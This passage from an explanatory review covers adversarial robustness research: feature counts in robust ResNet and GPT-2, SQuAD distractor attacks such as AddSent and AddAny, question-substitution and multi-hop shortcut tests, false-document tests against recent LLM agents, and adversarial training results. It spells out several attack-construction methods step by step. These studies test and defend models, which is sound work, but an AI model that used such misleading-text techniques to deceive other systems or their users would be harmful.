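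Counting features in a real network is harder because nobody knows in advance what they are. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's values x from a few active features:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each zᵢ is the strength of one feature and dᵢ is its direction. There are more features than neurons, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero. A common way to do this is to minimize

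‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18, an image classifier. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition because they could think of no other change that would lower the error. They could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether this affected its robustness.

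Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the set of features can also grow. They work out each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in the autoencoder and define the effective number of features as

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, the four count as about 2.6.

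In small image classifiers, adversarial training up to doubled this number when there were two classes, but reduced it by as much as 60% when there were ten. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to drop some.

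Bereska and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, on an easier set of pictures than Gorton and Lewis used. The effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by up to four times in the late ones. The rise contradicts the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's measurements. Reconstruction error and the effective number of features measure different things, and the effective number can rise because the network uses its existing features more evenly. Bereska and colleagues also caution that the counts depend on how one trains the autoencoder, so only comparisons under the same settings mean much.

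### Features in GPT-2

In September 2026, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) extended the question to a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, in seven ways, each time starting from the same published weights and using the same billion tokens in the same order. One version was trained normally. The other six were also trained on word vectors shifted by ten projected gradient steps, and they differed in the size of the shifts and in how much the shifted vectors counted in the loss.

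Elimadi had first tried to train models from scratch, but the ordinary one never properly learned the main task. Another model was trained against attacks that used only one gradient step. It looked robust against that attack, with a loss of 1.20, but its loss was 24.70 under the ten-step attack. Elimadi therefore considered only models that did almost equally well against both attacks. Four of the six did, and Elimadi used the most robust of them for the main comparison. The ten-step attack multiplied the ordinary model's perplexity by about five and the robust model's by about 1.4.

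The main task is completing a sentence with the right name. After "When Anna and Tom had finished lunch, Tom gave the bill to", the model should rank "Anna" above "Tom". The ordinary model was right 99.6% of the time and the robust one 99.4%, so Elimadi could compare how two almost equally accurate models do the same task.

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the values entering the eighth of the model's 12 blocks. Each had 12,288 features for 768 neurons, with about 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. On the name task, 1,196 features were active at the relevant words in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Autoencoders trained from other random starting points gave similar counts. The pattern also held without autoencoders, since a direct analysis of the model's values showed that their variation was concentrated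 in fewer directions after adversarial training.

Fewer features also accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer, 276 in the robust model compared with 343 in the ordinary model. These were similar shares of each model's active features, 23% and 21%, so the robust model used fewer features without relying more heavily on the most important ones.

### Does the model also use fewer connections?

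Having fewer active features doesn't necessarily make a model easier to understand, because the features could still interact in complicated ways. Elimadi therefore also measured circuits, which are parts of the network that can do a task without the rest. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 other processing units, and Elimadi's graph of the model has 32,491 connections, or edges, between them.

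To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with the two names swapped. The edges in the circuit keep their original values, and all the others take their values from the swapped version. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name survives:

faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped).

Y is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. If Y is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the swapped one and 3.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90%.

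Elimadi ranked the edges by their estimated importance and tried circuits of increasing size. The table shows the first size that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi considers a circuit faithful only at 85% or above. At 85%, the models need the same number of edges, despite the difference in features. The robust model needs a quarter as many edges as the other model at 90%, and an eighth as many at 95%.

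These ratios make the difference look larger than it is. With 1,000 edges, the robust model's circuit is 91% faithful and the ordinary model's is 87%. The ordinary model then improves slowly, reaching 90% with 4,000 edges and 91% with 8,000, so a gap of four points becomes a fourfold difference in the number of edges needed to reach 90%. The result at 95% is also less stable than it appears. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges, falls to 92% with 4,000, and rises to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% and stay there as edges were added, the ordinary model would need 16,000 edges and the robust model 8,000.

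The direction of the result holds up across models. All four of the robust models that passed the earlier check needed only 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. However, all the circuits come from the same 200 sentences, and Elimadi trained only one ordinary model on each collection, so the study doesn't show how much circuit size would vary between two ordinary models.

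The robust model was also worse at another task, completing a range of years. After "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", a model should favour numbers above 41. Its score is the total probability it gives to later years minus the total it gives to the rest. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and across the seven models the score fell steadily as robustness rose. The robust model used fewer features here too, 360 compared with 563, but that may be because it was worse at the task. Even on the name task, how strongly the model prefers the right name could have changed while accuracy was close to 100%.

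GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and Elimadi examined the features of only one layer. "Robust" here means robust to shifted word vectors. The study doesn't test attacks on actual text, and in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, training on shifted vectors made BERT easier for TextFooler to fool.

The counts also don't show which features the robust model stopped using, so they can't be used to determine whether those features were shortcuts or useful knowledge. Elimadi trained a separate autoencoder for each model, and the two sets of features don't correspond one to one. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single autoencoder on an ordinary and an adversarially trained model together, which would let researchers compare the features directly.

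## What do misleading passages show about reading comprehension models?

A reading comprehension model can often find the right answer without using the whole question. If a question starts with "who" and only one sentence in the passage shares its main words, the name in that sentence is usually the answer. Jia and Liang tested whether models trained on SQuAD had learned much more than this. They added to each passage a sentence that looks like it answers the question but is about something else, so the original answer stays correct.

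### Building a misleading sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, starts from the question. In the quarterback example, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" and the correct answer is John Elway. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Change what the question asks. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. Here, 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV. If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example alone.
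2. Invent a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fixed fake answer for each. For a person, it is always "Jeff Dean".
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. For the quarterback, the result would be something like "The name of the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV is Jeff Dean."
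4. Have people correct it. Five paid workers each edit the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer. One approved version was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."
5. Append each approved version to the end of the passage, run the model, and keep the version that produces the worst answer.

The sentence goes at the end because putting it in the middle might separate a word like "he" from the person it refers to. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, appends one of the approved sentences at random without running the model.

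A second attack, AddAny, does not require grammatical text. It appends ten random common words to the passage, then revises them one position at a time. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1 score. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, a half-right answer with an F1 of 0.5 a probability of 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.1, the expected F1 is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The attack uses this average because the F1 of the top answer alone stays the same until the model switches to another answer, so it can't show which words bring the model closer to switching. For a ten-word question, one pass over the ten positions takes about 300 runs of the model, and the attack makes up to six passes. A variant called AddCommon tries only the common words.

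### Sixteen models and some people

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two neural networks, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and on ensembles that combine several copies of each. The table shows F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
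| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve other published models that had not been used to develop it. Across all sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The most accurate model on ordinary passages, an ensemble called ReasoNet, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. The Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.6, perhaps because one of its layers compares distant parts of the passage with each other, which helps it gather all the evidence for an answer.

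Human F1 also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop occurs because the attack picks the worst of up to five results. If each group of workers carelessly got 5% of questions wrong, the chance that at least one of five groups would get a given question wrong would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the added sentences had no effect. With AddOneSent, which avoids this problem, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the sixteen models fell by almost 29 points on average. When a model went wrong under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

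Most of the sentences were grammatical and did not contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 that had made the BiDAF ensemble answer incorrectly. Only one contradicted the correct answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and seven had minor grammatical errors.

### Which questions survive

The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to keep its correct answer under AddSent when the question was short or shared wording with the original passage. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those it still got right and 11.8% of those it now got wrong.

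One would expect both patterns from a model that matches words. AddSent turns "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a statement about an NBC division that handles foreign television distribution, which still shares four content words with the question. If the question is as short as "Who founded Apple?", changing the name leaves only "founded" in common, so the added sentence is unlikely to mislead such a model.

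Jia and Liang attribute the errors to overstability, meaning that the models treat a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it described Tesla's move in 1880. This fits the AddSent results well but doesn't fully explain the results for ungrammatical words. AddCommon doesn't use the question's words, yet it still lowered the average F1 of the four models to 46.1. Some of that drop probably comes from quirks of the particular network. Word lists that AddAny built against one design, Match-LSTM or BiDAF, left the other with an F1 of 49 to 61, far above the scores in the table's last row. AddSent's sentences transferred much better, leaving the other design with an F1 of 33 to 40. Universal triggers for SQuAD, introduced two years later, also transferred unreliably.

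### What retraining taught the model

Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original data and copies of it with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. Paying workers to correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so they used the raw statements from the third step. They tested the retrained model on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a modified version that puts the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table shows the F1 scores.

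| Test passages | Trained on original data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training seems to have almost solved the problem on AddSent, but it raised the score on AddSentMod by less than five points. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the stock fake answers. The altered training data in effect contained a new dataset artifact, since the last sentence of an altered passage never held the answer. AddSentMod changes the position of the added sentence and the fake answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which learned behavior mattered more. Later training methods vary both the position and the fake answers.

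### Changing the question instead of the passage

A model that pays too little attention to the question should also keep its answer when someone changes the question. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the larger version of BERT, using SQuAD 2.0. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced that dataset, which added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. A model trained on it can reply that there is no answer, so it has a correct way to respond when the passage no longer answers the changed question.

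One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98% when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with a probability of 99% when "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

The attack finds such questions by replacing names with others of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" can become "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" or "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" Welbl and colleagues use a strict condition, counting an attack as successful only if the model gives its old answer to the changed question with a higher probability than it did for the original question.

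Replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered. Replacing other words succeeded on more than 60% with a very small search and on up to 95% with a large one. The researchers inspected 100 successful attacks and judged 84% of the name replacements valid, but only 51% of the word replacements. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense ("Who built the monks?"), or still had the same correct answer. If those shares hold for all successful attacks, replacing names produces valid attacks on roughly 46% of the questions and replacing other words on roughly 48%, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw success rates.

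The results depend heavily on the training data, and also on the model. With a small search, replacing names succeeded on 34% of questions for BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 and on 70% for BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer, so the model never learned to decline. In the large search, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept its answer on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT.

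BERT also originally assigned lower probability to the answers that the attack could preserve, averaging 72.9% compared with 83.8% for the others, and those answers were less often correct. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) found a related pattern in language models on classification tasks when they added distracting text to the prompt, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer. The more easily a model's answer changed, the more likely its original answer was to be wrong. Accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on inputs where the answer rarely changed. An unstable answer can therefore signal a likely error even when the correct answer is unknown.

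### Skipping a step

HotpotQA is a dataset of 113,000 questions that are supposed to require more than one fact. People wrote them from pairs of Wikipedia articles. For each question, the model receives ten documents, two with the evidence and eight that a search program chose for their similarity to the question. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A reader should first find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and then that the IFFHS voted Peter the World's Best Goalkeeper.

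A model can skip the first step, though, because no other document mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 sampled questions that were meant to require a linking fact.

To block the shortcut, they added documents that satisfy the second step but not the first. Another question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. The program copies the document about Tata, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The new document gives a headquarters, but nothing links it to Warrier. The program also adds a genuine document with the same title, because a model trained without it could learn to reject any document whose title appears only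 once.

When Jiang and Bansal added four misleading documents for each document that contained the answer, a strong model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the new errors, the model's answer included text from an added document. They left comparison questions, about a fifth of the test set, unchanged, so the whole loss must have come from the other questions, where it averaged about 20 points. They also checked 50 examples and found none in which an added document contradicted the correct answer.

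The same model lost only 9 points, from 43.12 to 34.00, when its training also required it to identify the sentences that contained the evidence. This suggests that the shortcut comes partly from what the training rewards. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't push a model to learn the first step if the model can answer without it. Some questions in HotpotQA don't need two steps. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence names the film, its director and its producers.

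### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Pretrained models already resisted AddSent much better than the networks of 2017. Welbl and colleagues measured an F1 of 66.0 for the larger BERT model on AddSent and 74.9 on AddOneSent. More recent measurements use other tests, and the results depend on whether the misleading text only resembles the answer or contradicts it.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared these two cases in *MisleadQA*. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with a correct passage, a true passage about something else, and a false one. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true but irrelevant passage gives the wage for 2016, and the false one gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both support the same wrong answer. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma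 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. For each model, they counted only the questions it could answer correctly without a passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer when given a passage.

| Misleading passage | Alone | With the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

In the condition closest to AddSent, where the true passage appeared alongside the correct one, the models almost never answered wrongly. This test is easier than AddSent in some ways, since each passage makes a single claim with an explicit year or place, and the models already knew the answers. But they showed the old weakness again when the correct passage was missing. In a separate check, the models recognised only 62.4% of the irrelevant passages as irrelevant, and even when they recognised one, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time.

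The 21.0% measures something different, because careful reading doesn't reveal which of two contradictory passages to believe. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second. Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and did not test larger commercial models.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should do with misleading text. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, include documents much like AddSent's, which shift the facts to a different subject without contradicting anything. They count a model as correct if it declines to answer, even though the documents include the correct answer. Jia and Liang would count that as an error, so scores from the two kinds of test can't be compared.

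For the strongest models, the best evidence on harmless but distracting text comes from *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents with charts and other visual material. It compares a model's accuracy when given only the pages with the evidence to its accuracy when given three pages retrieved by a search program. When those three included all the evidence, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19.9 and 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the Gemini model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

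The best models of 2025 did worse when given more irrelevant text. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), an agent has to find and resolve a problem hidden among many documents. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with 50 distracting documents. With 100, all three did worse, with F1 scores of 0.377 for GPT-5, 0.293 for Opus and 0.256 for Sonnet. Irrelevant text can even interfere with a model's recall of facts it has memorised. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that documents without the answer lowered its model's score on factual questions by 30% to 40% in relative terms. After the model was trained on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

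False text remains a serious problem for larger models. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised 96.0% of a set of false claims as misinformation, but only 58.8% when the researchers supplied evidence they had fabricated in two rounds. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents that search a collection of documents themselves. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must work out which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The evidence for one supplier is spread across several records, and the researchers added a short trade article that names another. The table shows accuracy in percent over all the tasks, each with one false document of this kind.

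| Model | Without the false document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

These drops are larger than those AddSent caused in 2017, but misreading explains only a small part of them, at least for GPT-5.4. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its accuracy from 12% to 28% in a single run. With all the records in its prompt, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. GPT-5.4 could usually identify the document as wrong when given the records, but it often stopped too soon when it had to search for them.

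## Does adversarial training produce better reading comprehension?

Adversarial training nearly always helps a reading comprehension model resist the attack it trained on. Its effects on resistance to other attacks and on performance with ordinary passages can differ, and studies often find a gain on one measure and a loss on another. Jia and Liang's retrained model, for example, resisted AddSent's misleading sentences but not a slightly modified version of them. In much of the later work, researchers try to improve on that result by varying the misleading sentences, which they call distractors.

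### Moving the distractor around

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, blamed the training data. Their version of the attack, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and takes the fake answer from other SQuAD answers of the same type. Random placement leaves the correct answer about as likely to be in the first or last sentence as it was before the insertion, so a model can no longer use position to identify the distractor.

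They tested this on an improved BiDAF network, with altered examples making up 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 scores.

| Trained on | Ordinary passages | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At beginning | At random | At beginning, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| Also AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| Also AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

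These tests separate the effects of position and fake answers, which Jia and Liang had changed together. Moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so the model had mostly learned where distractors appear. A model trained with the distractor always at the beginning had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.81 with it there and 60.22 with it at the end.

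The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored 2.6 points lower on the original attack and 17 to 30 points higher on the variants. But all four tests create distractors by altering the question and turning it into a statement. High scores show that the model no longer relies on position or stock answers, though it could still rely on some other feature that identifies distractors.

F1 on ordinary passages fell by 1.16 points. Wang and Bansal recovered most of this by giving the network information on whether each word in the question has a synonym or antonym in the passage, and vice versa. With this information and AddSentDiverse training, the network scored 84.49 on ordinary passages and 78.91 on AddSent. Without adversarial training, the same information raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60, presumably because a model rarely needs it to answer ordinary SQuAD questions. The test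 favours this approach because the information comes from WordNet, which AddSent also uses for its antonyms. About a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor, mainly where the attack had swapped names or produced a sentence that did answer the question.

### More attacks and a lower clean score

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, trained a model on six attacks at once. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and added one altered copy of each training example, made by a randomly chosen attack. The table shows F1 before and after this training.

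| Change to the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.17 | 78.83 |
| One distractor | 65.50 | 68.00 |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 79.44 |
| Distractor containing the correct answer's words | 68.91 | 80.16 |
| Answer sentence removed, distractor added | 77.75 | 91.41 |
| Synonyms in the answer sentence | 71.97 | 76.42 |
| Reworded question | 43.67 | 60.91 |

The score with two distractors rose by 34 points, while the score on ordinary passages fell by 2.34. After training, the model did much better with two distractors than with one, and slightly better with two than with none, which is odd for a model that has learned to read more carefully. Perhaps distractors are easier to recognize when two sentences both imitate the question.

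The score of 91.41 may also overstate the model's reading comprehension. The attack removes the sentence containing the answer, so the correct response is that there is no answer, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Training on this attack may just have made the model more likely to decline, which would lower its score on ordinary questions that have an answer.

To test whether the protection carried over to other attacks, the researchers trained a model on single distractors only. Its F1 with two distractors, a closely related attack, rose to 76.52, almost as high as with training on everything. F1 on reworded questions barely improved, from 43.67 to 45.23. With the answer sentence removed, F1 fell from 77.75 to 70.91, because the model more often took its answer from the distractor instead of noticing that the real answer was missing.

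### Letting a program choose the mixture

An equal mixture of attacks is an arbitrary choice, so Maharana and Bansal had a program search for a better one. The program picked a probability for each attack and combination of attacks, altered the training data accordingly, trained the model, and measured its F1 on development questions. It used that score to choose the next probabilities. They ran the search with reinforcement learning and with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the probabilities and tries the most promising ones next. Bayesian optimization needed at most 100 rounds and about a tenth of the computing resources that reinforcement learning did.

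The table shows F1 on test questions for models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

| Test questions | No adversarial training | Equal mixture | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 80.64 | 78.42 | 81.06 | 80.88 |
| News articles (NewsQA) | 44.95 | 46.30 | 46.82 | 48.95 |
| Web documents (TriviaQA) | 36.01 | 37.83 | 37.88 | 40.99 |

The equal mixture hurt the model on SQuAD but helped it on news and web text. The searches did better on all three. In the last two rows, part of their advantage comes from choosing the mixture with development questions from the target dataset (10,000 for TriviaQA). The Bayesian search also raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.2 points on German, Russian and Turkish questions that had been machine-translated into English.

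The Bayesian search's best-scoring training mixture for SQuAD used only three of the twelve options: single distractors, synonyms, and removed answer sentences. It left out double distractors and reworded questions, the two attacks that had hurt the original model most. The search therefore restored the clean SQuAD score partly by excluding these harder examples. For TriviaQA, the best mixture used all twelve options.

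It is unclear whether the model with the best SQuAD score also resisted attacks, because the only Bayesian mixtures for which Maharana and Bansal report attack results were tuned for other datasets and languages. The mixtures tuned for NewsQA and TriviaQA scored 77.13 and 78.48 with two distractors, close to the equal mixture's 79.44.

### One distractor or five

Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, varied the number of distractors instead of their position. Marcus used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate five distractors for each SQuAD question, then trained versions of ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on passages ending with zero to five of these distractors.

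Without adversarial training, one distractor cut the model's F1 from 83.9 to 29.3. Training with one distractor per passage raised F1 on such passages to 84.2. But the adversarially trained model scored only 34.4 when the passage had two distractors. It scored 24.1 when a single distractor came at the beginning, which was worse than the model trained without distractors did on the same passages.

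The models trained with four or five distractors did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end, and above 70 with two to five at the beginning, even though no training example had distractors there. However, they scored below 40 with just one at the beginning, and Marcus was unsure why.

One untested explanation fits all of these results. The model may have learned to treat a sentence as a distractor if it comes at the end of the passage or closely resembles other sentences in it. A single distractor at the beginning meets neither condition. This would also fit the odd result from Maharana and Bansal, whose model did better with two distractors than with one.

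All five adversarially trained models scored below the original on ordinary passages, and some of the training sentences may have contributed to that. Marcus rejected distractors that contained the correct answer, but some of those he kept still answered the question. For example, the correct answer to a question about how committees in the Scottish Parliament compare to other systems is "stronger". The distractor compares the same committees to elephants in the African savannah. A reader rejects it because it is absurd, but a model trained to reject it learns to ignore a sentence that addresses the question. In 29 of the 100 errors Marcus reviewed, the distractor had kept some of the question's names in this way.

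### Models that learn to avoid the right answer

The tests so far only insert misleading sentences, so a model can pass them by ignoring anything that looks inserted. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, checked for this with AdvRACE, a benchmark that alters multiple-choice exam questions in four ways. The first adds two misleading sentences, each combining an altered question with a different wrong option. The second swaps neighbouring letters in important words. The other two replace the wrong options, one with phrases taken from the passage and the other with phrases written by a language model. People answered 90% to 96% of a sample of these questions correctly.

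The researchers trained RoBERTa on each attack separately and on all four together. The table shows accuracy in percent, with one column for each kind of training.

| Test | None | Distractors | Swapped letters | Extracted options | Generated options | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Distractors | 62.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
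| Swapped letters | 69.4 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Extracted options | 48.8 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 89.9 |
| Generated options | 68.9 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Every kind of adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered questions. Training on distractors or swapped letters also made the model worse against each of the other attacks. Training on extracted options, however, helped against distractors, possibly because it discourages simple word matching.

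The model trained on distractors scored 88.0 on passages with two misleading sentences, six points higher than on the same passages without them. This is suspicious, because misleading sentences should not make a passage easier. Each distractor repeats a wrong option, so the model probably learned to reject any option that appears in one. That would let it rule out two of the three wrong options.

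To confirm that something like this was happening, Si and colleagues inserted a sentence made from the original question and the correct answer. This should make the task easier, and it raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 95.8%. The model trained on distractors scored 19.7%, and the one trained on all four attacks scored 11.3%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so both models were avoiding the right answer when a sentence stated it plainly.

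Random placement can't prevent this problem, which occurred even though Si and colleagues inserted their distractors at random points. The training data lacked inserted sentences that were true and relevant. Wang and Bansal's tests could not have revealed the problem, because every inserted sentence in them was misleading.

The high scores on replaced options are also weak evidence of comprehension. RoBERTa was trained and tested on the options alone, without the passage or question. It chose correctly 73.8% of the time when the wrong options were extracted phrases and 83.7% when they were generated, compared with 39.8% for the original options. The model could evidently distinguish the correct answers, which people had written, from the wrong ones, which programs had supplied.

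### Which changes a model can learn to ignore

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, altered the existing text of the passage rather than adding a distractor sentence, and kept the answer intact. They replaced 25% of the characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours among word vectors, or paraphrased the sentences that did not contain the answer. They also varied how much of the training data they altered. The table shows how many SQuAD questions BERT answered incorrectly. With no alterations in training or testing, it answered 1,732 incorrectly.

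| Training passages altered | Lookalike characters | Replaced words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,028 | 2,981 | 1,766 |
| Half | 1,931 | 2,858 | 1,951 |
| All | 1,856 | 2,941 | 1,966 |
| All, plus the originals | 2,176 | 2,876 | 1,951 |

Adversarial training removed most of the extra errors caused by lookalike characters, and altering half the training passages worked nearly as well as altering all of them. This makes sense because the lookalikes come from a fixed list, so a model can learn which letter each one stands for. Training had no clear effect on errors from the other two kinds of alteration.

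Replacing words can destroy information that training cannot restore. In one example, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Two annotators judged that only 65% of the passages with replaced words kept their meaning, compared with 83% of the paraphrased passages. The paraphrases caused only 34 extra errors before adversarial training, so there was almost nothing for it to fix.

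On TriviaQA, adversarial training again helped against lookalike characters, reducing BERT's errors from 7,608 to about 5,900, but it slightly increased errors on replaced words. All of these comparisons use the same kind of alteration in training and testing, so they don't measure protection against other attacks or the effect on ordinary passages.

### Why shifted word vectors can raise the clean score

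Embedding-space training, by contrast, usually improves performance slightly on ordinary passages but gives limited protection against distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to reading comprehension with a method called PQAT.

Standard adversarial training shifts each word's vector separately, so "rock" gets a different shift each time it occurs in a passage. PQAT keeps two tables of shifts, one for passages and one for questions, each with one entry per vocabulary word. Every "rock" in the passage gets the same shift, and a "rock" in the question gets a different one. The researchers reasoned that repeated words in a passage share a meaning, while the question has a different role, which is to specify what the model should look for. For each batch of examples, the program takes two gradient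 steps. On SQuAD, each step changes a word's entry by 2% of the length of its vector. The tables are needed only during training, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

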